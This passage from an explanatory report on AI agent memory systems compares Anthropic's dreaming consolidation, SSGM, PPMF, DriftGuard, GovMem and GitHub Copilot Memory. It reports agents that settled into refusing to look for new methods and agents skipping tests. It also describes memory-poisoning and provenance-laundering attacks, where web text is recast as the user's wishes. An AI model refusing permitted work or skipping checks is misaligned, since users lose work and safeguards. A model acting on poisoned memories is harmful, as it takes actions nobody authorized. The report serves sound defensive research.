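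Contradictions are also easier to see in a batch. Somebody approving "skip the slow tests" on its own may not remember that the store contains an instruction to run every test before a release. A dream can find corrections from other sessions, too. In Kwon's tests of mem0 and LangMem, somebody correctly said early on that Alice was an administrator, but she later lost that status. When the same session mentioned the change, both products updated the memory and the agent made no wrong grants. When it didn't, the agent granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. The test used only four sessions per condition, but it suggests that a model reading 100 sessions has a better chance of finding the correction, provided the developer included the session that contains it.

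People may also take a single large review more seriously than many small ones, just as Claude Code's users seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. But a rewritten store can be much longer than a plan, and checking the 60 entries against the sessions behind them would take two hours at two minutes each. The reviewer would also have to look for what the model left out, which isn't visible in the new store. A program can compare the old and new stores, but after a thorough reorganization the list of differences may be as long as the store. Rejecting the whole store because of a few bad entries would waste the good changes, so a busy reviewer has a reason to accept all of it.

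Smaller units would make this easier. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes another memory system with a dreaming process, in which a model looks for problems among related memories and plans a specific change for each one, such as a merge or an archived entry. The system records what each consolidated memory came from. A reviewer could therefore accept one merge and refuse another. OpenAI has moved toward larger units. The process behind ChatGPT's improved memory, which OpenAI also calls dreaming, now produces a prose profile instead of a list of facts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

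Another difficulty is that a Claude model writes the new store for agents that also run on Claude. Anthropic says dreaming can reveal recurring mistakes and "workflows that agents converge on." The agents using Anthropic's shared notebook converged on refusing to look for new methods. A model reviewing their memory might have listed this as a problem, which would have helped the researchers, or recorded it as the team's established way of working. A model with training similar to the agents' could well judge the refusal reasonable. Having another company's model check the new store would reduce this risk but not remove it.

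Developers can also test a new store before adopting it. *Remember Before You're Asked* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions about its own memories, checks whether it can retrieve the answers, and repairs the store where it can't. The system beat the strongest competing systems by 4.0 points on one memory test and 9.1 on another. But it copies the expected answers from the store, so a false memory that is easy to find would pass. Developers could better test a changed goal or habit by giving fresh agents the same tasks with the old store and the new one, and comparing what they do.

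The launch post gives one result for dreaming. Harvey, which uses Managed Agents for legal work, found in its own tests that completion rates rose about sixfold, so its agents had previously completed at most about one task in six. The agents' memories included workarounds for file types and tools, which either work or visibly fail, so the result is weak evidence about memories whose harm is harder to see.

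### What repeated summarizing does to a memory

Lam and colleagues call the main danger semantic drift and illustrate it with a user who likes mildly spicy food. A first summary says the user "likes spicy food," a later one says the user "loves very spicy food," and the agent ends up recommending wings made with extremely hot ghost peppers. Because each rewrite looks acceptable next to the previous version, the error is obvious only when the summary is compared with the user's original words.

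The example is invented, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured a similar decline. They gave GPT-5.4 19 abstract visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, updating its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only a little over half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles together, it still solved every one after 50 rounds.

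This favors dreaming over a system that rewrites its memory after every session. But if a developer adopts each new store and uses it as the input to the next dream, the dreams form a chain of rewrites too. A session that isn't among the 100 transcripts then survives only in earlier summaries. More capable models delay the decline but don't prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% of puzzles without memory. When Zhang and colleagues let it manage its own memory freely, it reached a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5 started at 78%, peaked at 80% and fell to 68%, ending below its score without memory.

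To find the cause, the researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons:

| How the model updated its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

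In Zhang and colleagues' figures, hiding earlier lessons added 20 points, while ending the rewriting added about 7. This suggests that the influence of earlier lessons matters more than rewriting, although they describe rewriting as the most damaging step. A dream reads the old store alongside the transcripts, so earlier conclusions can influence how the model interprets new evidence. A developer could check for this by having a model summarize the transcripts without the old store and comparing the summary with the dream's output.

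The researchers also found that lessons lose the conditions under which they apply, just as the note about slow tests lost its deadline. However, both experiments measured skill at puzzles, and neither used Anthropic's dreaming or tested for changes in an agent's goals.

### SSGM: checking memory against a permanent log

Lam and colleagues propose a remedy called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM. It starts with a write check. When the agent proposes a change, the system compares it with a set of protected core facts and rejects it if the two contradict each other:

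Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ∪ G(ΔM, M_core)

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the current memory, ΔM is the proposed change and M_core is the set of core facts. The check G returns the change if it is consistent with the core facts and nothing if it isn't.

Accepted changes go into a working memory that the system can edit and the agent uses for its tasks. When the agent retrieves something, a second check withholds entries that are too old or that the user has no right to see. The system also keeps the raw observations in a permanent, append-only log. At regular intervals, it uses this log to correct whatever has drifted in the working memory.

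The write check alone might not catch a change from "likes spicy food" to "loves very spicy food." The two statements don't contradict each other, so the new one could pass unless the original preference was a core fact. The log would still contain the word "mild," so the system could use it to correct the summary.

The paper measures drift by comparing embeddings of the memory and of an ideal, accurate version:

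δ = 1 − similarity(E(memory), E(truth))

A value of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the drift after T rewrites is at most T × ε. If the system reconciles its memory every N rewrites, the drift is at most N × ε plus any error left after reconciliation. For example, with an error of at most 0.001 per rewrite, the limit after 1,000 rewrites is 1. Reconciling every 20 rewrites lowers the limit to 0.02 plus any error left after reconciliation.

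This argument assumes that reconciliation works, which is the hardest part to achieve if a language model has to do it. A small δ can also hide a change that matters, since "mildly spicy" and "very spicy" may have similar embeddings. Lam and colleagues don't test SSGM, but they offer hypotheses for others to test, including that drift will level off with SSGM and keep growing without it. They warn that the checks would slow the agent down and that a strict write check could reject real changes, such as a new address. A log that nobody can erase also conflicts with people's rights over their personal data.

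If the log records one of the agent's own conclusions, such as "tests are optional here", as an observation, reconciliation could restore it to working memory after someone had removed it. To prevent this, the log would have to distinguish what the agent observed from what it inferred.

Dreaming already has some of these parts. The session transcripts can serve as a log, and the model can use them to correct the store. Anthropic's documentation describes no protected core facts, but a developer can instruct the model to preserve certain content unchanged. Dosu, a company that builds memory for agents, says in *Agent Memory* (2026) that it keeps the raw record of every episode and summarizes from those records each time, not from its last summary. The puzzle results support this approach, although reading the whole history takes more computation as the history grows.

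### Whether consolidation strengthens an agent's own conclusions

A conclusion that appears once will probably disappear. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from real products, on seven models. In one type of case, the assistant suggested a lasting choice and the user never responded. The models left the suggestion out of memory 73% of the time and kept it as a suggestion 14% of the time. In the remaining 13%, nearly half of the cases where the suggestion survived, they recorded it as the user's own decision.

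Across all seven types of case, which also included reports from third parties and tools, 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and models made this kind of mistake. The exception dropped every claim in question. These promotions matter because agents given a bare memory acted on it about as often when the user hadn't authorized the action (50%) as when the user had (49%).

Each of these claims came from a single message, so the study doesn't show what happens to a conclusion that keeps coming up. Several memory systems treat repetition as a sign of value. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes an optional process that moves notes into long-term memory. In the April 2026 version, one mode's default thresholds required at least three retrievals from two different queries. The consolidation prompt in *H-Mem* (2026) requires at least two distinct sources. These rules filter out passing remarks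 but not a habit such as skipping the slow tests, because the agent supplies the repetition. Consolidation is therefore likely to weaken a one-off conclusion and strengthen one the agent has acted on repeatedly, though the second effect is inferred from how the systems work, not from a direct test.

Dreaming's preference for the latest value adds to the risk. A user might tell the agent in March to run every test, and the agent might write in May that tests are optional. If the model treats these as two versions of the same fact, it keeps the agent's note because it is newer. H-Mem instead prompts the model to record a conflict without choosing a side, so that somebody who knows what the user wanted can decide.

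Instructions can also preserve the record of doubt. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep claims they would often have dropped, the models gave those claims too much authority in 56% of cases. Telling the models to preserve who made each claim and whether the user had agreed cut this to 10%. The format of the note also affects whether doubt is preserved. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon had two Claude models compress notes under tight word limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 56% of cases when it was on a separate line, such as "CERTAINTY: hedged," and in 41% when it was in brackets after the claim. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30% and 14%.

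Developers could try both methods in dreaming, since its instructions can set conventions for the whole store. The instructions could require every entry to state its source and certainty on separate lines, and forbid the model from replacing a user's instruction with an agent's inference. Kwon's figures suggest that some labels would still be lost, so a reviewer should compare the labels in the new store with those in the original before adopting it.

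## PPMF: limiting what a memory can authorize by where it came from

When a language model writes a label into a note, another model can drop the label when rewriting the note. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such labels where no model can change them. Their system, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), lets untrusted information into memory but limits which actions that information can justify.

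PPMF addresses provenance laundering, which happens when an agent summarizes untrusted text, such as a web page or email, into memory and presents the content as the user's own preference or usual way of working. The summary may drop the suspicious wording that a filter would look for. Six models laundered provenance in 87% to 100% of the malicious test cases when their instructions didn't ask them to keep track of sources. The damage doesn't always show immediately. In one set of tests, memories written by the small model Qwen2.5-3B led to an unauthorized action in only 8% of cases, but 99% of them made outside content appear to come from the user.

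### The three stages

Suppose an agent is helping someone order posters. It reads a print shop's payment address on a web page and writes, "The user pays the print shop at this address." In the first stage, PPMF stores this as a structured record, m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e):

| Symbol | Field | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Content | The sentence about the payment address |
| s | Source | A web page |
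| τ | Trust level | External |
| h | Transformation history | Page text, then a model's summary |
| r | Risk labels | Payment |
| e | Whether the memory derives from external observations | Yes |

There are six trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

The model that writes the memory supplies only the content. The platform (the software that runs the agent) fills in the other fields, such as the channel through which the text arrived, from its own records. The platform does this because the model has just read untrusted text, and whoever wrote that text can influence what the model writes. If the model could set the trust level, someone might raise it for a web page by writing there that the user had approved the page. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a similar idea. When a memory system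 weighted information by its source, 50 false observations failed to overturn a belief that rested on four trusted ones, but a single false observation overturned the belief when the system judged trust from the wording.

Showing the source to the agent wouldn't solve the problem either. Kwon found that agents granted access exactly as often when a false memory cited a forged "system of record" as when it cited no source. PPMF therefore has an ordinary program read the trust fields and decide what the agent may do.

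In the second stage, the program determines which memories support each argument (a specific value such as an account, a recipient or a file) of a proposed action. If the agent cites a memory, the program uses that one. Otherwise, it converts the argument to a standard form and looks for memories that record the same target. If several match, it keeps them all, and if the match is partial or missing, it treats every retrieved memory as support. An approved memory about a different shop therefore can't authorize the use of the print shop's address.

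The least trusted support then sets the limit:

authority(q) ≤ min authority(oᵢ)

Here q is one claim in the memory, such as the address, and the oᵢ are the observations that support it. When sources are mixed, taking the minimum prevents an attacker's claim from gaining authority just by appearing beside something the user said. The same rule covers tools, so if a trusted tool reads a web page, its output counts as external. Only an event that the platform itself records, such as a confirmation by the user, can raise a claim's authority, and only for the same person, target, type of action and scope.

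In the third stage, a gate compares the claim's authority with the risk of the action. Reading or searching requires external trust or higher. Navigation, such as opening a saved workflow, requires user history. Purchases, password changes and actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or deleting a file, require a user-confirmed memory.

If the user asks where the print shop takes payments, the agent can look up the address and answer, because reading requires only external trust. If the user then asks the agent to pay for the posters, the gate stops the payment and asks for confirmation. The user checks the address against the invoice and confirms it, the platform records this, and the payment goes through. Augment Code's Memory Review would have asked the user about the note as soon as the agent proposed it, whereas PPMF asks only if the agent tries to do something risky with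 it.

### Results and what they depend on

Xu and colleagues tested PPMF on a small set of simulated web tasks. An attack counted only if it changed something on a local server, for example by making a purchase or deleting a file. They also adapted 3,680 pages from BrowseSafe-Bench, a benchmark for agents that browse the web.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded, simulated tasks | Legitimate actions completed, simulated tasks | Attacks that succeeded, web pages | Legitimate actions completed, web pages |
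|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 100% | 100% | 60.9% | 98.5% |
| Gate without source records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPMF | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A broader content filter let through 30% of the attacks in the simulated tasks and blocked every legitimate action. The source records and the gate were both necessary. In one set of tests, 97% of attacks succeeded when the summaries only described their sources in words and no gate checked them, compared with 87% for ordinary summaries. A strict method of guessing the source from a memory's wording blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient one let through 98% of attacks.

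PPMF's perfect scores depend heavily on how the tests were built. The legitimate actions had a recorded confirmation, the attacks lacked one, and PPMF reads that record. The results show that the rule still works after a summary has hidden the source of its content. PPMF isn't designed to tell an honest web page from a malicious one, and the results aren't evidence that it can.

The check took about 0.15 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that it blocks legitimate actions when source records are missing. With 20% of those records removed, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions completed fell to 81%. The share was 79% when there were 20 irrelevant memories besides the one the user had confirmed and the agent could retrieve only ten, because it sometimes failed to find the confirmed one. Retrieving 20 raised the share to 99%.

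Users also have to answer the requests for confirmation. In 50 test cases where the memory lacked enough authority, a single confirmation let the action proceed. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how often real users would have to confirm actions or how carefully they would do so. If users approved payment addresses as readily as Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands, they would undo much of the protection. PPMF should request confirmation less often than a system that reviews every memory, which may help users pay attention.

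The guarantee also assumes that the platform's records are correct. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they mislabeled 10% of the actions as read-only, 11.2% did. Protection against tampering with these records is still uncommon, since Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they surveyed. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which proposes storing sourced facts separately from inferences, lists mem0 among the products that lose a fact's source when they update it. A developer using such a product would have to change how it stores memories before a gate like PPMF's could work.

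### The authority of an agent's own inference

PPMF was designed for text from outside, and none of its six trust levels is for the agent's own conclusions. Suppose an agent invents the note "tests are optional here" based on a user's request to hurry and on changes the user accepted. Under the minimum rule, the note could inherit the "user history" level even though the user never said it. That level isn't high enough to authorize a purchase or a deletion, so the gate would still prevent some of the possible harm.

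Confirmations create a bigger gap. Suppose the user confirms one small payment to the print shop, and the agent concludes that the user approves of paying the shop in general. Because all the evidence is user-confirmed, the conclusion could count as user-confirmed too. In the experiments, a memory was either confirmed or not, with no limit on the amount, so a much larger payment to the same address might pass. Xu and colleagues suggest adding limits on amount and time. Those would help with payments, but an agent could still draw a bad conclusion from reliable evidence.

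In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) sorts memories by whether they came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source. Memories from users and trusted tools may authorize actions, but the agent's own inferences form a separate, low-authority class that may only inform them. A note that the agent derives from untrusted text remains untrusted. An action that relies on untrusted information needs either support from two independent trusted sources or the user's single-use approval for that exact action.

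Across eight models, attacks that disguised where their content came from succeeded 68% of the time without a defense and never with Louck's. The defense still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources supported. But these attacks all used planted text, so the results don't show what happens to conclusions the agent reaches by itself. The gate's published procedure allows an action if the value it checks doesn't come from untrusted memories, so it would apparently allow a value found only in a note the agent wrote from trusted evidence. A developer worried about self-generated goals would need to make the gate stop those values too.

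He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, draw finer distinctions. They separate observed events and reports from interpretations, beliefs and hypotheses, and anything that depends on a hypothesis can never become an observed event or a report. They also count two memories as independent only if they trace back to entirely separate sources. Ten notes that trace back to the same source would count as one piece of evidence, which would help with consolidation systems that treat repetition as a sign of value. In 24 hand-written test cases, their system presented none of the 19 unsupported claims as established and kept all five supported ones. The tests didn't involve a language model, though, and the system controls what an agent tells people about itself and its users, not what the agent does.

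Deciding what belongs in a separate class is the hard part. "The user asked for a quick fix" is a report, while "the user prefers speed" is an inference, but the agent writes both in its own words, so a platform that classifies notes only by where they came from can't tell them apart. If it treats everything the agent writes as inference, the user's real instructions lose their authority as soon as the agent summarizes them, and the user has to confirm them again. If a model sorts the notes, it will make mistakes like those Zhan and colleagues found.

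A workable compromise would be to give the user's authority only to exact quotations from the user, each linked to the original message, and to give everything else the agent writes the lower level. A program can then check that the quoted words are the user's, though quotations take up more space and an agent can still apply one too broadly.

Storing the reasons for an inference would also help. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes agents that record the basis for each verdict, so that they can recheck the verdict when that basis may have changed. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls. If the note "skip the slow tests" were tied to that afternoon's deadline, the agent would have a reason to reconsider it the next day. The method fails when the agent doesn't record its reasons or records the wrong ones.

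### Harms that need no high-risk action

A low-authority class restricts only the actions that a gate examines, and much of the harm described so far doesn't involve a risky action. A gate would have had nothing to block when the agents sharing Anthropic's notebook stopped looking for new methods, because that was an omission, as is skipping tests.

A memory can also change how an agent carries out something the user did ask for, as with Marcus's catalog merge in MEMDRIFT. PPMF aims to stop actions the user hasn't authorized, so it would probably allow a weaker setting within an authorized action.

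Another gap is that a memory can affect an agent's answer without a tool call, for example by causing it to leave out a warning. Louck reports that planted memories continued to bias answers under every defense tested, including TMA-NM, the system described above. Xu and colleagues add that a series of low-risk actions can together do serious harm, which PPMF doesn't fully address.

Developers can deal with some omissions by making a safeguard a condition of a later action. If the release tool requires a recent test result, the agent can't release untested code, whatever is in its notes. This works for safeguards that somebody thought of in advance. Such a rule is much harder to write for open-ended work like research, where the harm may be that an agent stops pursuing a promising idea.

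### DriftGuard: finding the memory behind an action

PPMF checks what supports an action, so it can miss a memory like the one about Marcus's short showers, which influenced the agent without justifying any action. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead traces what caused the action.

They take a recorded run back to the moment before an action and have a model rewrite one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction. The agent then continues from the same point, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. After three such comparisons, a majority vote sets each part of a drift score:

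drift score = (action changed, attack removed, violation removed, task recovered)

Each part is 1 or 0. The last is 1 if a task that failed with the original memory succeeds with the rewritten one.

Replaying a task for every memory is about 20 times slower than DriftGuard and too slow for everyday use. The researchers therefore trained a fairly small model on the replays to predict the four results from information available before the agent acts. If any prediction is above a set threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

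DriftGuard reduced attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6% across three kinds of attack and three sets of tasks. Agents also completed more tasks in every combination of attack and task set, with task success rising from 11.5% to 56.1% in the most severe case. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6.19 for the fastest competing defense. This delay is far longer than that of PPMF's check, but DriftGuard doesn't require the user to confirm anything.

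Identifying the responsible memory is harder than these figures suggest. In one test, based on a set of attacks from Dash and colleagues, about 4% of the memories caused harmful drift. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the harmless memories by mistake, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones, while the best general-purpose model found 40%. At those rates, about four in five of the memories DriftGuard flags would be harmless. These false alarms are tolerable in DriftGuard because it rewrites a flagged memory and tries to keep the useful parts, but a person reviewing the flagged entries would spend most of their time on harmless ones.

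The replays could be useful for studying an agent's own goals, since they don't require an attacker or a risky action. For example, they could help settle whether the entry in Anthropic's notebook changed the other agents' decisions. The trained model is less likely to help, because it learned from planted attacks, and Pan and colleagues warn that the defense may not work against unfamiliar ones. The rewriting model also has to classify an instruction as harmful, and it might classify a conscientious refusal as reasonable.

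DriftGuard's replays also change only one memory at a time. If "skip the slow tests," "tests are optional here" and several records of untested changes all encourage the agent to skip tests, removing any one of them may make no difference, so each would look harmless. The more memories supported a habit, the harder it would be to trace. An investigator could instead remove every memory derived from the same original entry, but that requires source records like those PPMF keeps.

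## GovMem and GitHub Copilot Memory: checking the evidence behind a memory

A memory from a trusted source can still be wrong, because an agent can misread a file and a user can be mistaken about their own project. GovMem, which three researchers proposed in July 2026, examines the evidence for a claim before the claim enters memory. GitHub's Copilot Memory stores claims about code more freely and has agents check the evidence for a claim each time before using it.

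### Why repetition can mislead

Some memory systems treat repetition as a sign that a memory is valuable, but agents often share a model, a prompt, a tool or a notebook, so one mistake can appear in many memories. In the invented example about slow tests, all the notes traced back to one rushed afternoon.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the value of observations that aren't independent. Suppose n observers estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two observers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

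σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent observers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose ten agents report that a project's tests are optional, and their errors correlate at 0.8:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2 ≈ 1.2

The ten reports count as about 1.2 independent ones. More agents would barely help, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. This example is only illustrative, and GovMem doesn't use the formula.

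A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for agents that read one another's work. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model debate multiple-choice questions. On two tests, the answers became so similar that a team of any size would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent agents. But the study measured how similar the answers were, and agents can also agree because they are right.

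In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Agents on one team usually run on the same model and read the same notes, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated than these.

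### How GovMem decides

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a separate agent that reads the records of other agents' work and rules on each memory they propose. GovMem first groups observations that make a similar claim. For each observation, it keeps the source, the prompt, the earlier event it came from, the environment and a level of trust. It then checks whether the claim has independent support, whether any evidence contradicts it, and how broadly it applies.

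To assess support, GovMem checks whether observations share an origin. Those that came from the same prompt, tool, earlier event or intermediate text don't count as separate votes. This avoids estimating ρ, which would require knowing how often the agents are wrong together. The approach needs detailed records, and GovMem has to read the original events because a summary by the agents it is checking may already contain their mistake.

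GovMem also searches for records that contradict or narrow the claim, and compares the scope of the evidence with that of the proposed memory. A written rule that every release needs a full test run would count against "tests are optional here." The scope comparison should show that evidence from a single afternoon can't support a rule for the whole project. GovMem then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

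The researchers use the term "false promotion" for storing a claim that the system shouldn't have stored automatically. To qualify for automatic storage, a claim must have supporting evidence that is independent or explicitly verified, a clear scope, and no strong counterexample, and it must not mislead a future agent. A true statement can therefore count as a false promotion if its support is copied.

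### What people found when they checked GovMem's decisions

In tests with synthetic data, 59.7% of the stored memories were false promotions when every repeated claim was stored. GovMem lowered this to 4.0% while still storing 96% of the valid claims, and it sent 15% of all claims to a person. Qi and colleagues built the data around the signals GovMem looks for, so a good result was likely.

A harder test used 120 candidate memories from the records and reports of the researchers' own projects. People labeled 67 of them safe to store. The table compares GovMem with simpler rules, using counts calculated from the published rates.

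| Rule | Stored automatically | False promotions | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every repeated claim | 120 | 53 | 0 |
| Check the number of sources and the scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 to judge each claim | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Send every claim without independent evidence to a person, and check the rest for sources and scope | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |

The share of false promotions was 37.1% when checking sources and scope, and 3.2% with GovMem. But GovMem stored only 30 of the 67 safe memories. The other 37 were among the 83 candidates it sent to a person for review. Sending every claim without independent evidence to a person was nearly as safe and took much less of people's time. On the 35 candidates held out of development, GovMem's share of false promotions was 11.1%, but this reflects a single false promotion, the only one in the table.

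The labels support the worry about repetition. In a subset of 83 candidates, people judged 15% of the claims with independent support unsafe to store, compared with all 22 claims that rested on copied sources, shared prompts, untrusted evidence or evidence of unknown origin, and five of the seven in which an agent had only repeated itself. Part of this gap arises because the standard for judging claims requires independent or verified support. The figures don't show how many of the rejected claims were untrue.

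GovMem did worse on other people's agents. Qi and colleagues tested it on public records from two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In small pilots with partly automated labels, GovMem made no false promotions. They then extracted 361 harder candidates, and people examined 133 of them in detail. Of these, 72 were candidates that GovMem's rule would have stored but that already looked doubtful, 50 were borderline, and 11 had passed an extra automatic check for verification.

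The reviewers found none of the 133 safe to store automatically. They rejected 114 and marked 19 as needing further review. Because the researchers had mostly picked doubtful cases, we can't infer from this how often GovMem would fail on ordinary ones. The 11 are more worrying, because the reviewers rejected all of them even though they had looked like the best candidates in the pool. The evidence counted as verification was mostly routine output from a testing program, warnings, file listings, failed edits or the agent's own account of its debugging. An agent's report that "all tests passed" can be accurate without showing that the lesson it drew is correct.

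Two people labeled the 133 candidates separately and agreed on only 78, which isn't much better than chance. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a claim or investigate it further, and they never agreed to store one. A company that relies on one reviewer per memory should therefore expect the outcome to depend partly on who is reviewing. Qi and colleagues present GovMem as a way to diagnose risky memories and don't claim that it can write memory efficiently on its own. They have designed a test of whether false promotions harm agents' later work but haven't run it.

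### How GitHub Copilot Memory checks a claim

In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, published in January, GitHub (2026) explains why it checks memories when agents use them. A fact about a codebase can stop being true when somebody changes the code, and it may be true in one branch (a parallel version of the code) but not in another. GitHub considered a background service that would merge duplicates, settle conflicts and remove outdated entries, much as Anthropic's dreaming does. It decided against this because it expected the service to be complex and expensive at GitHub's scale, and agents would still have to reconcile memories with the code when they read them.

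When a Copilot agent finds something that seems likely to matter later, it can store a memory with four fields: a subject, the fact, citations to specific lines of code, and the reason for keeping it. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a proposed change finds the same version number in the client software, the server and the documentation. It stores the fact that they must match, cites the three lines, and explains that a mismatch could cause bugs. An agent that later changes one of the version numbers can use this memory to update the others.

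At the start of a session, the system loads the most recent memories for that repository (a project's store of code). GitHub prompts the agent to open the cited lines before it applies a memory. If the lines support the memory and it proves useful, the agent renews it. If the code contradicts the memory, or the cited lines don't exist, GitHub's prompt encourages storing a corrected version. *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, more recent documentation for the code editor, describes a voting system in which the agent can upvote a memory it has verified, or downvote an outdated one and store a replacement.

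GitHub's *About GitHub Copilot Memory* explains that agents check a memory's citations against the current branch and use only facts that pass. If an agent learns something from a change that the team later abandons, the memory should therefore have no effect unless the current code also supports it. The system deletes any memory unused for 28 days, and this period may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses the memory.

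Asking the agent to forget a memory only downvotes it. To delete it permanently, users must go to the settings on GitHub's website. Since May, according to GitHub, administrators have also been able to switch memory off for a repository, which stops agents from storing or reading its facts but doesn't delete existing ones. Few people may ever look at these settings, because Copilot Memory has been on by default for individual subscribers since March (GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026)).

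### GitHub's tests

GitHub planted false memories in repositories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. According to GitHub, agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, though it doesn't say how many cases there were. This is encouraging for memories with plainly bad citations, but a memory that cites real, relevant code and infers too much from it would be a harder test.

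GitHub also tested whether memory helped. It had agents fill a store by working on old tasks, with an unusually large share of the memories coming from abandoned work. An agent then reviewed later code changes with and without the store. With the store, precision, the share of the agent's comments that were right, rose by 3%, and recall, the share of real problems it found, rose by 4%. In trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77% with memory.

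These results show that developers benefited from the system as a whole, but not how much the checking contributed, because GitHub reports no trial in which agents had the same memories but didn't check them. Merge rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer in a hurry may merge a change that hasn't been through the slow tests.

### Checking at storage compared with checking at use

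GovMem's main drawback is the time people must spend reviewing memories. The imaginary company's 1,000 agents propose 12,000 memories a day. If GovMem sent 69% of them for review, as it did with the researchers' own projects, people would have about 8,300 to examine each day, which would take 277 hours at two minutes each. The simpler rule in the table would send about 5,900, which would take 197 hours. Either would be far too much for most companies, so a check like GovMem's makes more sense for a small number of memories that many agents will read.

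Copilot's check takes a few file reads and doesn't need a person. GitHub found that it added no significant delay. The agent has to repeat the check whenever it uses a memory, but it doesn't have to check memories that are never used. The check could take much more work outside software, where it might mean phoning a supplier or repeating a measurement.

Checking a memory when it is used also works better for facts that go out of date, because GovMem can reject only claims that are already outdated when an agent proposes them. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating every retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against its current environment.

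That depends on the agent checking. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested agents that inherited six memories about a business and could look up the records behind only two before choosing what to do. One memory stated that a targeted discount had lost customers and mustn't be used again. In the first run, agents looked up its record 20% of the time, compared with 67% when the memory didn't mention the loss or the ban. When a newer record had withdrawn the ban, they followed the outdated memory in 77% of cases. The wording apparently made the matter look settled, so the agents used their lookups on other memories.

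In this setting, forcing one of the two checks to go to the ban raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150. In another version, an instruction to check memories that state a limit on one of the available actions raised the number of matching decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. Telling the agents when each record had last changed made no clear difference. Nakayashiki tested the instruction only where the outdated limit applied to the most tempting action, not where it applied to a different one. With four checks for six memories, agents looked up the ban 89% of the time, so the problem is much smaller when agents can check more of their memories. This supports Copilot's use of short citations, which an agent can quickly open for every memory it wants to apply.

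A program could also make the decision instead of the agent. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that ties each claim to the exact code used to verify it. When the system marks a claim as stale, it withdraws the claim instead of letting the agent weigh it. This prevents the agent from ignoring a warning, as some models in Kwon's tests did. Such a system would probably also withdraw some claims that are still true, for example after an edit that tidied the code without changing what it does, and an agent would have to verify them again.

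The opposite argument, for updating memories when new information is stored, is strongest for facts that people state in conversation. *STALE* (2026) argues that reliably retiring outdated memories when new information arrives matters more than correcting them when someone asks a question. If a user mentions moving to Lisbon, the agent is already writing a memory and can retire the old address at the same time. Waiting would not help, because there is no file to check later. Code is different because a colleague can change it without involving any agent that holds a memory about it.

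Both kinds of check must confirm that a citation supports the memory, not just that it points to something real. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 memories that models had written from long conversations. The citations failed to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. For about 60% of those unsupported by their citations, the support was elsewhere in the earlier conversation, so a check that read only the citations would have rejected many valid memories.

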